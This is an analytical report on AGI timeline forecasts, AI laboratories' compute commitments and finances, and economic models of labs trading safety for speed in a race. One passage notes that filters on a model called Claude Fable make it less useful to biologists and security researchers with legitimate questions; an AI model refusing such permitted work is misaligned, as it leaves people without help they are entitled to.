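Most heads of the laboratories expect AGI or something like it by about 2030. In spring 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI was likely if scaling held for another year or two. In Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade, which fits his and his co-founders' view in 2010 that DeepMind was a 20-year project. Musk said the same week that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "in sight" but gave no date.

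OpenAI has the most specific goal. In October 2025 Altman and Pachocki said they aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki added that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards the 2028 target. This target isn't quite a forecast, since it is what OpenAI hopes to achieve if the work goes well. Even so, March 2028 is later than the date the AI Futures Project now expects for a similar milestone.

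Several earlier predictions have come due or are about to.

| Who and when | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | Wrong |
| Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, an hour's talk with a model could be like talking to a well-educated person | Largely right |
| Musk, spring 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
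| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Too early |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Nearly due |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Altman, August 2026 | A system he would call AGI by the end of 2026 | Nearly due |

Amodei's prediction about code was too early even for his own company, where Claude wrote just over 80% of merged code eight months after the deadline. Anthropic also sent the White House an official forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, and Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. Claude has since contributed to new results in mathematics, but the forecast was for intellectual ability at the level of Nobel laureates across most disciplines. METR found in the autumn that Claude couldn't yet make the most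 important contributions to model training on its own. Progress over the next few months would have to be extraordinary for the forecast to come true.

Altman can meet his own deadline just by calling something AGI. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's newest public model in early December was still GPT-6.2 Astra.

Independent forecasters have made the opposite mistake of expecting progress to be too slow. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute now thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been too slow at some times and too fast at others. In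 the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and he later moved it earlier again.

The leaders' dates for AI replacing people in broad areas of work were too early, while the outsiders underestimated how soon AI would pass specific tests. A forecaster could avoid both errors by expecting AI to pass tests quickly but take longer to replace whole occupations.

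### What insiders know and what they gain

Laboratory employees use new models months before customers do, and they see experiments that outsiders never hear about. METR's assessment was an unusual test of how useful this knowledge is. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had started the process because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's team doubted this but changed its mind after seeing the data. thezvi complains that the laboratories had been saying so openly all along and that people should have believed them sooner.

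But predicting that AGI is near also helps the leaders raise money and recruit. People who believe that AGI is close are more likely to join a company trying to build it, so even sincere employees are not a neutral sample of experts.

Their incentives are mixed. As Rodriguez describes, Anthropic has promised to monitor all its internal AI development and make its models much harder to steal by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's research. Admitting that it has reached this point therefore commits the company to expensive work. A statement in a share prospectus also carries legal risk that a remark in an interview does not.

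It is reasonable to trust insiders more about existing models than about dates. They have tested the existing models, but nobody at a laboratory has seen the models of 2028, and insiders have a poor record of predicting dates. A dated prediction with a clear test, such as the one about the research intern, is more useful than a statement that AGI is close, especially if somebody outside the company checks the result.

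### The case for a longer wait

LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence because they learn from text, which describes the physical world very incompletely. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He thinks AI must learn to predict the consequences of actions from sensory experience like this before it can plan as people do.

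If he is right, general-purpose robots and AGI in the full sense could take much longer than the laboratories expect. The objection applies less to automated AI research, which consists mostly of code, mathematics and text. Laboratories also now train on images and video. If the missing piece is a new method, an AI that was good at research might help to find it.

Marcus emphasises reliability, arguing that language models imitate patterns and go wrong in situations unlike those they trained on. He wants to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. The mathematical results of 2026 count against the claim that the models can only repeat what they have seen. They also support part of his remedy, because Lean is a symbolic system that catches the models' mistakes. If such tools can fix this weakness, it need not delay AGI by much, but most jobs have no equivalent of Lean.

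At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include making a Nobel-calibre discovery and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus pays $2,000 if he loses and receives $20,000 if he wins, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because the sources of recent gains are expensive to extend. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, but reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade gives it at most one bit of information per attempt, even though an attempt may run to thousands of tokens. Letting a model reason for longer also helps, but the laboratory pays for the extra computing every time someone uses the model. The usual reply is that researchers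 keep finding more efficient methods and computing budgets are still growing. METR tentatively found no bottleneck within a year, which supports this reply but doesn't extend to 2028.

Ord also disputes the size of the speed-up. He argues that without the one-time jump from Mythos Preview's larger training run, Anthropic's scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. According to Rodriguez, Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part Anthropic let it publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result using public data but ended up convinced that it was right.

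If the speed-up stays constant, the difference between the two estimates is modest. Research that would have taken four years at the old pace would take 2.9 years at Ord's figure and 2.1 years at METR's. Forecasts for 2027 depend much more on whether the speed-up keeps growing.

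## Buying compute when the date is uncertain

A laboratory must buy computing power before it knows which forecast is right. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Capacity it orders in December 2026 will arrive between the end of 2027 and mid-2028. By then AI may be doing most of a laboratory's research, or the models may be only somewhat better than today's.

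Revenue is just as hard to foresee. Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much. Few people ordering chips in early 2025 would have planned for that growth. Anthropic writes in its share prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. The shortage was partly outside its control. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) notes that cloud providers have sometimes refused to sell Anthropic as much capacity as it asked for.

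A laboratory that buys too little compute turns customers away and slows its own research, while one that buys too much pays for idle machines, possibly for years.

### What the laboratories have to spend

Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside money and outside data centres.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
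| Cash and similar assets, end of September | $132 billion | over $130 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for compute | $901 billion up to 2045, of which $452 billion before the end of 2030 | about $750 billion by the end of the decade |
| Money raised in the autumn | $107 billion | $15 billion |

Anthropic's results come from its filings, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its commitments come from its 10 November amendment, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from people who have seen its accounts. Its loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The Wall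 Street Journal reported OpenAI's commitments and cash in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

Lower published totals for Anthropic's commitments usually cover fewer kinds of contract. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. About 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

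Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, passing the previous record of $75 billion set by SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion goes to Anthropic and the rest to selling shareholders. Another $26 billion came from a private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Several of these companies supply Anthropic's computing power, so part of their investment will return to them as sales.

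OpenAI had more trouble raising money. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In the autumn it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but settled for a smaller round at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company struggled to close even a $20 billion round.

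Alphabet and Meta build most of their own data centres and pay for them largely with advertising revenue. In July Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. Meta planned at the start of the year to spend $115 billion to $135 billion. Each company plans to spend more this year than the $70.7 billion Anthropic has committed for the next 12 months, although Anthropic's figure is largely rent rather than the purchase of buildings and machines.

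The amount of compute each laboratory already has is harder to establish. The industry measures it in gigawatts of electrical power drawn by the computers. OpenAI reported about 1.9 gigawatts for 2025. Epoch AI estimated in September that Colossus 2, the SpaceX site built for Grok and the largest AI data centre in operation, drew a little under one gigawatt. Anthropic does not disclose its total. The investment firm InterCapital lists Anthropic contracts for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, but the Google chips only start to arrive in 2027.

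### OpenAI's run rate

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Nine days later, she put it at $50 billion in a follow-up for Axios, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

The best source is OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who gave the lower number on the record. She said in a November interview that the company had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter and reached a run rate of about $50 billion, as the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). The run rate can be higher than four times the quarter's revenue, or $40 billion, because sales grew during the quarter and because OpenAI calculates it by adding its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of the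 latest usage.

Mills's sources told her that somebody had "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to $70 billion, using Anthropic's accounting method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record all $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) instead attributes the number to investors who heard that revenue had grown 70% and applied that growth to an old figure of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. Neither account traces the number to OpenAI's usual measure of revenue.

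Anthropic has higher revenue than OpenAI by either accounting method. It books its partners' fees under sales and marketing, which equaled about 19% of its revenue in the first half of the year. Even if all of that spending went to partners and the percentage stayed the same, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by OpenAI's method would be about $13.7 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

### How much to order

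Shops face a small version of the same problem when they order newspapers or winter coats before they know how many they will sell. Economists call the standard solution the newsvendor rule. Let Cu be the loss for each unit the buyer is short, and Co the loss for each unit left unused. Ordering one more unit avoids a loss of Cu if demand turns out to be higher than the order, and adds a loss of Co if it doesn't. The extra unit is worth buying until these two balance, so the best order is the demand level whose probability of not being exceeded equals

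Cu / (Cu + Co)

If having too little compute costs as much as having too much, the buyer should order for the median forecast. If having too little costs nine times as much, the buyer should order enough to meet demand in 90% of cases.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. A laboratory is ordering capacity for 2028. Every $1 billion of capacity that customers use brings in $3 billion, so a shortage costs $2 billion in lost profit per unit and an unused unit costs $1 billion. (Anthropic's real revenue was about $2 for each dollar it spent on all its compute in the spring, and nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of the year.)

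| What happens by 2028 | Chance | Capacity customers would use | Chance that demand is this or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 30% | $20 billion | 30% |
| Progress stays steady | 30% | $60 billion | 60% |
| Progress speeds up | 25% | $120 billion | 85% |
| Powerful AI arrives | 15% | $400 billion | 100% |

The ratio is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. An order of $60 billion covers only 60% of the cases, so the right order under the rule is the next level, $120 billion. The average profit is $96 billion with that order and $84 billion with an order of $60 billion. Ordering for powerful AI would lose $58 billion on average.

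The rule treats every lost dollar alike, so it ignores the risk of bankruptcy. Suppose the laboratory has $50 billion in reserve and there is a 30% chance that progress slows. If it orders $120 billion of compute and progress does slow, it takes in only $60 billion, and the $60 billion loss bankrupts it. With an order of $60 billion, it breaks even in the same situation and never goes bankrupt. The larger order earns $12 billion more on average, so it is worth a 30% risk of bankruptcy only if the company's later profits are worth less than $40 billion. Investors value the leading laboratories at over a trillion dollars, and if later profits are worth anything near that, the smaller order is clearly better.

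Bankruptcy has the same effect as a higher Co, the cost of each unused unit. If that cost were $3 billion instead of $1 billion, the ratio would fall to 40% and the rule would give $60 billion.

### Why Amodei did not buy for his own forecast

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if he expected powerful AI so soon. Amodei was about 90% confident that it would arrive within ten years and had a hunch that it would arrive in one to three. Anthropic's revenue had also been growing roughly tenfold a year, and if that continued, it would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

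He answered that if he bought a trillion dollars of compute a year based on that trend and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He was also unsure how soon powerful AI would earn money once it existed, because customers need time to adopt it. A laboratory that was right about the technology could therefore still go bankrupt while waiting for the revenue.

Fast growth makes small timing errors expensive. If revenue grows tenfold a year and reaches each level six months late, the company has only 32% of the revenue it planned for on any date. If revenue only doubled each year, the company would have 71% after the same delay.

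Anthropic has since made enormous compute commitments, but they are still smaller than a bet on his forecast would require. Its deals with SpaceX, made between May and October, are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and a five-year equipment lease dating from around the end of September adds $125.2 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. After the first 12 months, Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. To keep earning $2.08 for each dollar it spends on compute, as it did in the spring, it would need about $244 billion in revenue a year over that period.

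That is 3.6 times its third-quarter pace. If revenue doubled every year, Anthropic would reach that level in under two years. The plan therefore depends on growth that would be extraordinary in almost any other industry, but not on a country of geniuses in a datacenter. If one did appear in 2028, Anthropic would almost certainly have too little compute.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has taken a larger risk relative to its income. Its $750 billion in commitments averages about $184 billion a year until the end of 2030, or 3.7 times its run rate. Anthropic's ratio is about 1.6. If we used the $70 billion figure for OpenAI's run rate, its ratio would be 2.6, still well above Anthropic's. OpenAI also spends much more than it earns, so it will need new investors as well as new customers.

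OpenAI's commitments may be less rigid than the current $750 billion total implies. Altman spoke in November 2025 of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and three months later OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. This suggests that headline totals include plans the company can change, although the two figures cover different periods and so don't establish a cut of more than half. The Wall Street Journal did not report how much of the $750 billion OpenAI would owe if it used none of the capacity.

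Google has less to lose from overbuying. It can use spare chips for search and YouTube or rent them to cloud customers, including Anthropic, so each surplus chip costs it less and, under the rule, it should order more. It also holds a stake in Anthropic worth over $100 billion at the listing price. A failed bet on Gemini would hurt Google's profits but would be very unlikely to bankrupt it. Google doesn't pay for everything out of current income, however. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions its plan to raise $80 billion for building AI capacity.

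Meta can use spare chips to choose posts and target advertisements, though it has no stake in a rival laboratory to fall back on. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow if superintelligence came early. In terms of the stocking rule, he thinks Cu is larger than Co. Amodei may well agree, but Anthropic, unlike Meta, might not survive a mistake of that size.

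### What an order reveals about beliefs

The laboratories' spending on compute is better evidence that they expect AGI soon than an interview is, because a company that signs a lease has to pay even if it is wrong. The spending isn't proof, although people often cite it as such, because the size of an order also depends on the buyer's reserves and on how much it would lose by ordering too much or too little.

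In the illustration, a laboratory following the rule and ignoring bankruptcy would buy for powerful AI only if the chance of powerful AI exceeded one in three. An order of $120 billion would therefore be consistent with any chance of powerful AI from zero to a third, provided that the chance of rapid progress or better was at least a third. An outsider who saw the order could tell that the buyer wasn't very pessimistic, but not whether it expected powerful AI. Once bankruptcy matters, even a laboratory that expects powerful AI very soon may place a small order, because buying a year too early could bankrupt it.

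A lab's supplier may also bear part of the loss. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover up to about $43 billion of the shortfall, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The guarantee makes it easier for Anthropic to order more equipment without being more confident in future demand. It does show that Broadcom is confident in that demand, but Broadcom also has another reason to offer it, because it earns money from selling the chips.

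SpaceX is renting capacity to Anthropic that it could have used to train Grok, which suggests that it expected to earn more from the rent than from its own models, at least for now. According to InterCapital, however, either side can leave the contract they signed in May with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could take the machines back if it needed them for Grok, so the deal is weak evidence of what it expects in 2028. The same clause makes the deal less risky for Anthropic than a total running to 2029 implies.

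How a laboratory uses its compute is better evidence of how much progress it expects than how much it buys. Serving customers can cover its own cost with today's models, but research pays off only if later models are better. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of its compute bill. That is strong evidence that it expects large improvements, but it does not establish that Anthropic expects AGI by a particular date, because a company that expected ten years of steady progress would also spend heavily on research.

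Investors' money is even weaker evidence, because investors disagree so widely. Before Anthropic's listing, the research firm New Constructs valued the company at $150 billion, a tenth of its value at the offer price, counting employees' shares and options. An analyst at Melius Research expected the shares to nearly double from the offer price within two years.

### How the bills press a company to release

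Once a laboratory has signed a compute contract, its costs are largely fixed, but its income can still change. Customers who pay by use supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many can leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, roughly 1% of what it has since promised to spend. It warns investors in its prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth to slow.

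New models are the most direct way to keep those customers. OpenAI's sales surged after GPT-6 appeared in September, then stalled, and people familiar with its finances largely blame the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2. At the end of November its annual run rate was still about $50 billion, roughly $12 billion, or nearly 20%, below its internal outlook for the quarter. Customers may have held back for other reasons, including Anthropic's competing models, but the episode shows how soon a laboratory needs another success.

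Some of Anthropic's contracts add to this pressure. Anthropic can pay part of its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes that can later convert into shares. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, a difference of nearly $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Franzen points out that failing to meet one obligation could put Anthropic in default on others.

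Anthropic could still afford a short delay. Its commitments require it to pay about $1.36 billion a week over the coming year, and in the third quarter it took in about $1.30 billion a week from models it had already released. It also has well over $200 billion in cash after the listing. A delay would be harder to afford later, when the payments rise to about $2.25 billion a week and older models may have lost customers to newer ones. OpenAI is less able to afford a delay because it already loses over $10 billion a quarter and wants to list its shares in 2027, although it did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in October over safety concerns.

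Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models and argued that the new capital made this easier. Anthropic's ownership gives the promise some support, because outside shareholders can't force a release. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. However, Anthropic still has to pay its landlords and lenders whether or not it releases anything.

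## Why competition can reduce caution

A laboratory with debts is under pressure to release AI models even if it has no rivals. Competition adds to that pressure, because a rival may release its model first if the laboratory spends three more months on safety tests. Economists and political scientists have studied this trade-off between speed and safety with mathematical models. These are too simple to forecast what OpenAI or Anthropic will do, but they help identify when a race leads people to take risks they would all rather avoid.

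### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

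A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower can let it win, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower. It can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which is worth almost s − d. Overtaking is better if

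s − d > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > d / e

The leader can therefore raise its safety level only to d / e, up to a maximum of 1, without losing its lead. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows safety of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 allows safety of 0.8, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

If the leader were ahead by 0.1 and chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would get an expected value of 0.3 by standing aside and almost 0.5 by overtaking. The leader would then cut its own safety to get back in front, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety level had fallen to 0.2. Both would end up worse off, with the leader's expected value falling from 0.6 to 0.2 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.1.

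Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ, so skill matters more than cutting corners when µ is high. The average gap between the best two teams is µ / (n + 1) for n teams, which is a third of µ for two teams and a sixth for five. The leader therefore tends to have less room for caution when there are more teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

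### What the teams know about each other

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The paper's summary says that danger grows as teams learn more about each other, but its results don't always show this. The safest case is always the one in which teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only their own, depending on the enmity between teams and how much skill matters.

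A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. A weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ rises. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both are. At high µ, adding teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

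Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Laboratories in 2026 know far more, since they can all test one another's products.

### When the leader can still lose

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety,

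probability that team 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

The number m determines how decisive a lead is. A team that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases a team's chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge if m is below about 6 and more dangerous if m is higher.

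Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4. The satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof of a narrow Soviet lead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. Both episodes had other causes, so neither is a test of the model.

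A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. As the route to a bomb became clearer, the Americans turned to secrecy and spent far more. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can have the same effect even if unfounded. They gave the excitement over language models in 2023 as an example, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now, but an accurate forecast of AGI in 2027 would encourage corner-cutting in the same way.

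The first model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a laboratory can do harm by testing an AI system that never leads the field. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions affect the risk too. If both teams' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither team knows its capability, each team chooses a safety level up to 45% lower, because part of the benefit of its caution now goes to a rival it doesn't want to win.

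### Frustrated followers

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which competitors learn more about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A follower waits if it has little chance of winning or is only moderately hostile to the leader. The danger comes from a follower that is very hostile and just capable enough to win by deploying at once. If that follower catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then get the same performance more safely.

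A tie can therefore be safer than a gap, which contradicts the simple rule that a longer lead allows more safety. If enmity is high, the laboratories most tempted to cut corners may be those several months behind, such as Meta and xAI in the summer, rather than the two leaders. The model does not establish whether a laboratory seven months behind is close enough to benefit from taking that risk.

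In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 341 participants played a game of this kind. They often chose the unsafe option in all three versions, including the one in which the risk to themselves could reach 90%. As the title indicates, being behind encouraged them to do so. A company's board may behave differently, but the result makes it harder to assume that personal risk is enough to restrain a competitor.

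Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, a follower can hold back its most powerful version if each attempt to use it has an 18% chance of causing a disaster. If that chance falls to 16%, both sides deploy their most powerful versions, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster. Larger safety improvements do reduce the total risk, but a modest advance in safety research might persuade a laboratory to release something it would otherwise have held back.

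### Whether the winner takes all

These models assume a single winner, but today's AI market doesn't have one. The leading AI system is usually overtaken quickly, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have large revenues. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that even advanced AI might not produce a single winner if several developers reach it at about the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery prevent a monopoly.

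Fast copying has two opposite effects on the ratio d / e. It shortens the lead, d, which leaves less room for caution, but it also makes coming second less bad, which lowers e. If d and e both halve, the leader can maintain exactly as much safety as before. We therefore can't tell whether a race is dangerous from short leads alone.

Enmity (e) can also come from distrust. Several of the laboratories' founders did not trust a rival with AGI, and a founder with that view has a high e even if both companies would stay profitable. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not get AI first, which implies high enmity towards Chinese developers. A single winner could also become more likely later if recursive self-improvement let a small lead grow.

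*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single prize with profits that continue until a disaster ends them for both companies. Each company can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge. In this model, pacing means advancing no faster than safety knowledge.

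To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose that racing at full speed adds 20 percentage points a year to a company's own profit growth and subtracts 10 points from its rival's. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leading company is ahead of safety knowledge.

If both companies slow to half speed, each gives up 5 points of growth a year. When the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, slowing down isn't worth that loss even if they do it together, so they race. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 points. When the risk is above 10%, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so a race at full speed cannot last. Between 5% and 10%, the companies can keep racing or keep to the slower speed, because each does what it expects the other to do.

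The heads of two laboratories have described themselves as in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer asked Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

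The laboratories' revenue is growing much faster than 20% a year, which raises the level of risk at which self-interest alone would stop a race. But the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. Executives who also cared about the people harmed by a disaster would slow down at a lower level of risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that competitors will race no matter how large the shared disaster would be. In its model, coming first brings a large advantage, and a company that expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway cannot avoid the disaster by waiting. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect its choice. The two results differ largely over whether a company's restraint can change what its rival does.

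### Publishing capability measurements

OpenAI and Anthropic share the top public score on the ECI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a published tie is the worst case, because any caution would put a company behind. Withholding the scores would not help much, since each company can test the other's products on the day they come out. The choice to publish or withhold scores therefore matters mainly for unreleased models.

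Secrecy about unreleased models can make a race worse if a laboratory overestimates what its rival has, as the United States did with Soviet missiles. It also makes restraint harder to maintain, because a company that has promised to slow down can race in private and build a lead before anyone notices. In the example of continuing profits, with a discount rate of 15% and a disaster risk of 5.5% a year, companies keep to a slower pace only if none can hide its progress for more than about a year. If the risk is 5.1%, the limit is about ten weeks. Laboratories already keep finished models to themselves for weeks or months.

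Faster disclosure of companies' decisions does not always help end a race. *Racing to Ruin* considers companies that can stop permanently but don't know whether their rival would ever stop. If each learns of the other's decision too slowly, both may race until disaster. But when trust is moderate, somewhat faster disclosure can also prevent an early stop, because each company prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

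When a laboratory discloses its best score, rivals mainly learn how close they are, which can intensify a tight race. For mutual restraint, they need to know whether it has slowed down, which they can learn from evidence of how fast it is training new models. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping to a limit without publishing its internal scores. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger when laboratories are trying to slow down together than when they are nearly level and nothing restrains them.

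### Whether safety slows a laboratory down

In the first two models, gaining a unit of safety means losing a unit of performance. But some safety work does not reduce performance. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to follow instructions, so a laboratory that makes its agents more obedient and predictable also makes them easier to sell. Amodei writes that customers, like job candidates, sometimes push companies towards responsible practices, but he gives no figures, and he runs a company that markets itself on safety.

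He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission, which implies that safety is not always profitable. The filters on Claude Fable are a smaller example, since they make the model less useful to biologists and security researchers with legitimate questions.

Customers mostly punish the failures that affect them. They have much less reason to pay for a lower risk of a catastrophe that would mainly harm strangers, and they can't observe that risk when they choose a model. Competition may therefore reward reliability while still encouraging laboratories to cut precautions against catastrophe.

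### Cooperation and talk of a race

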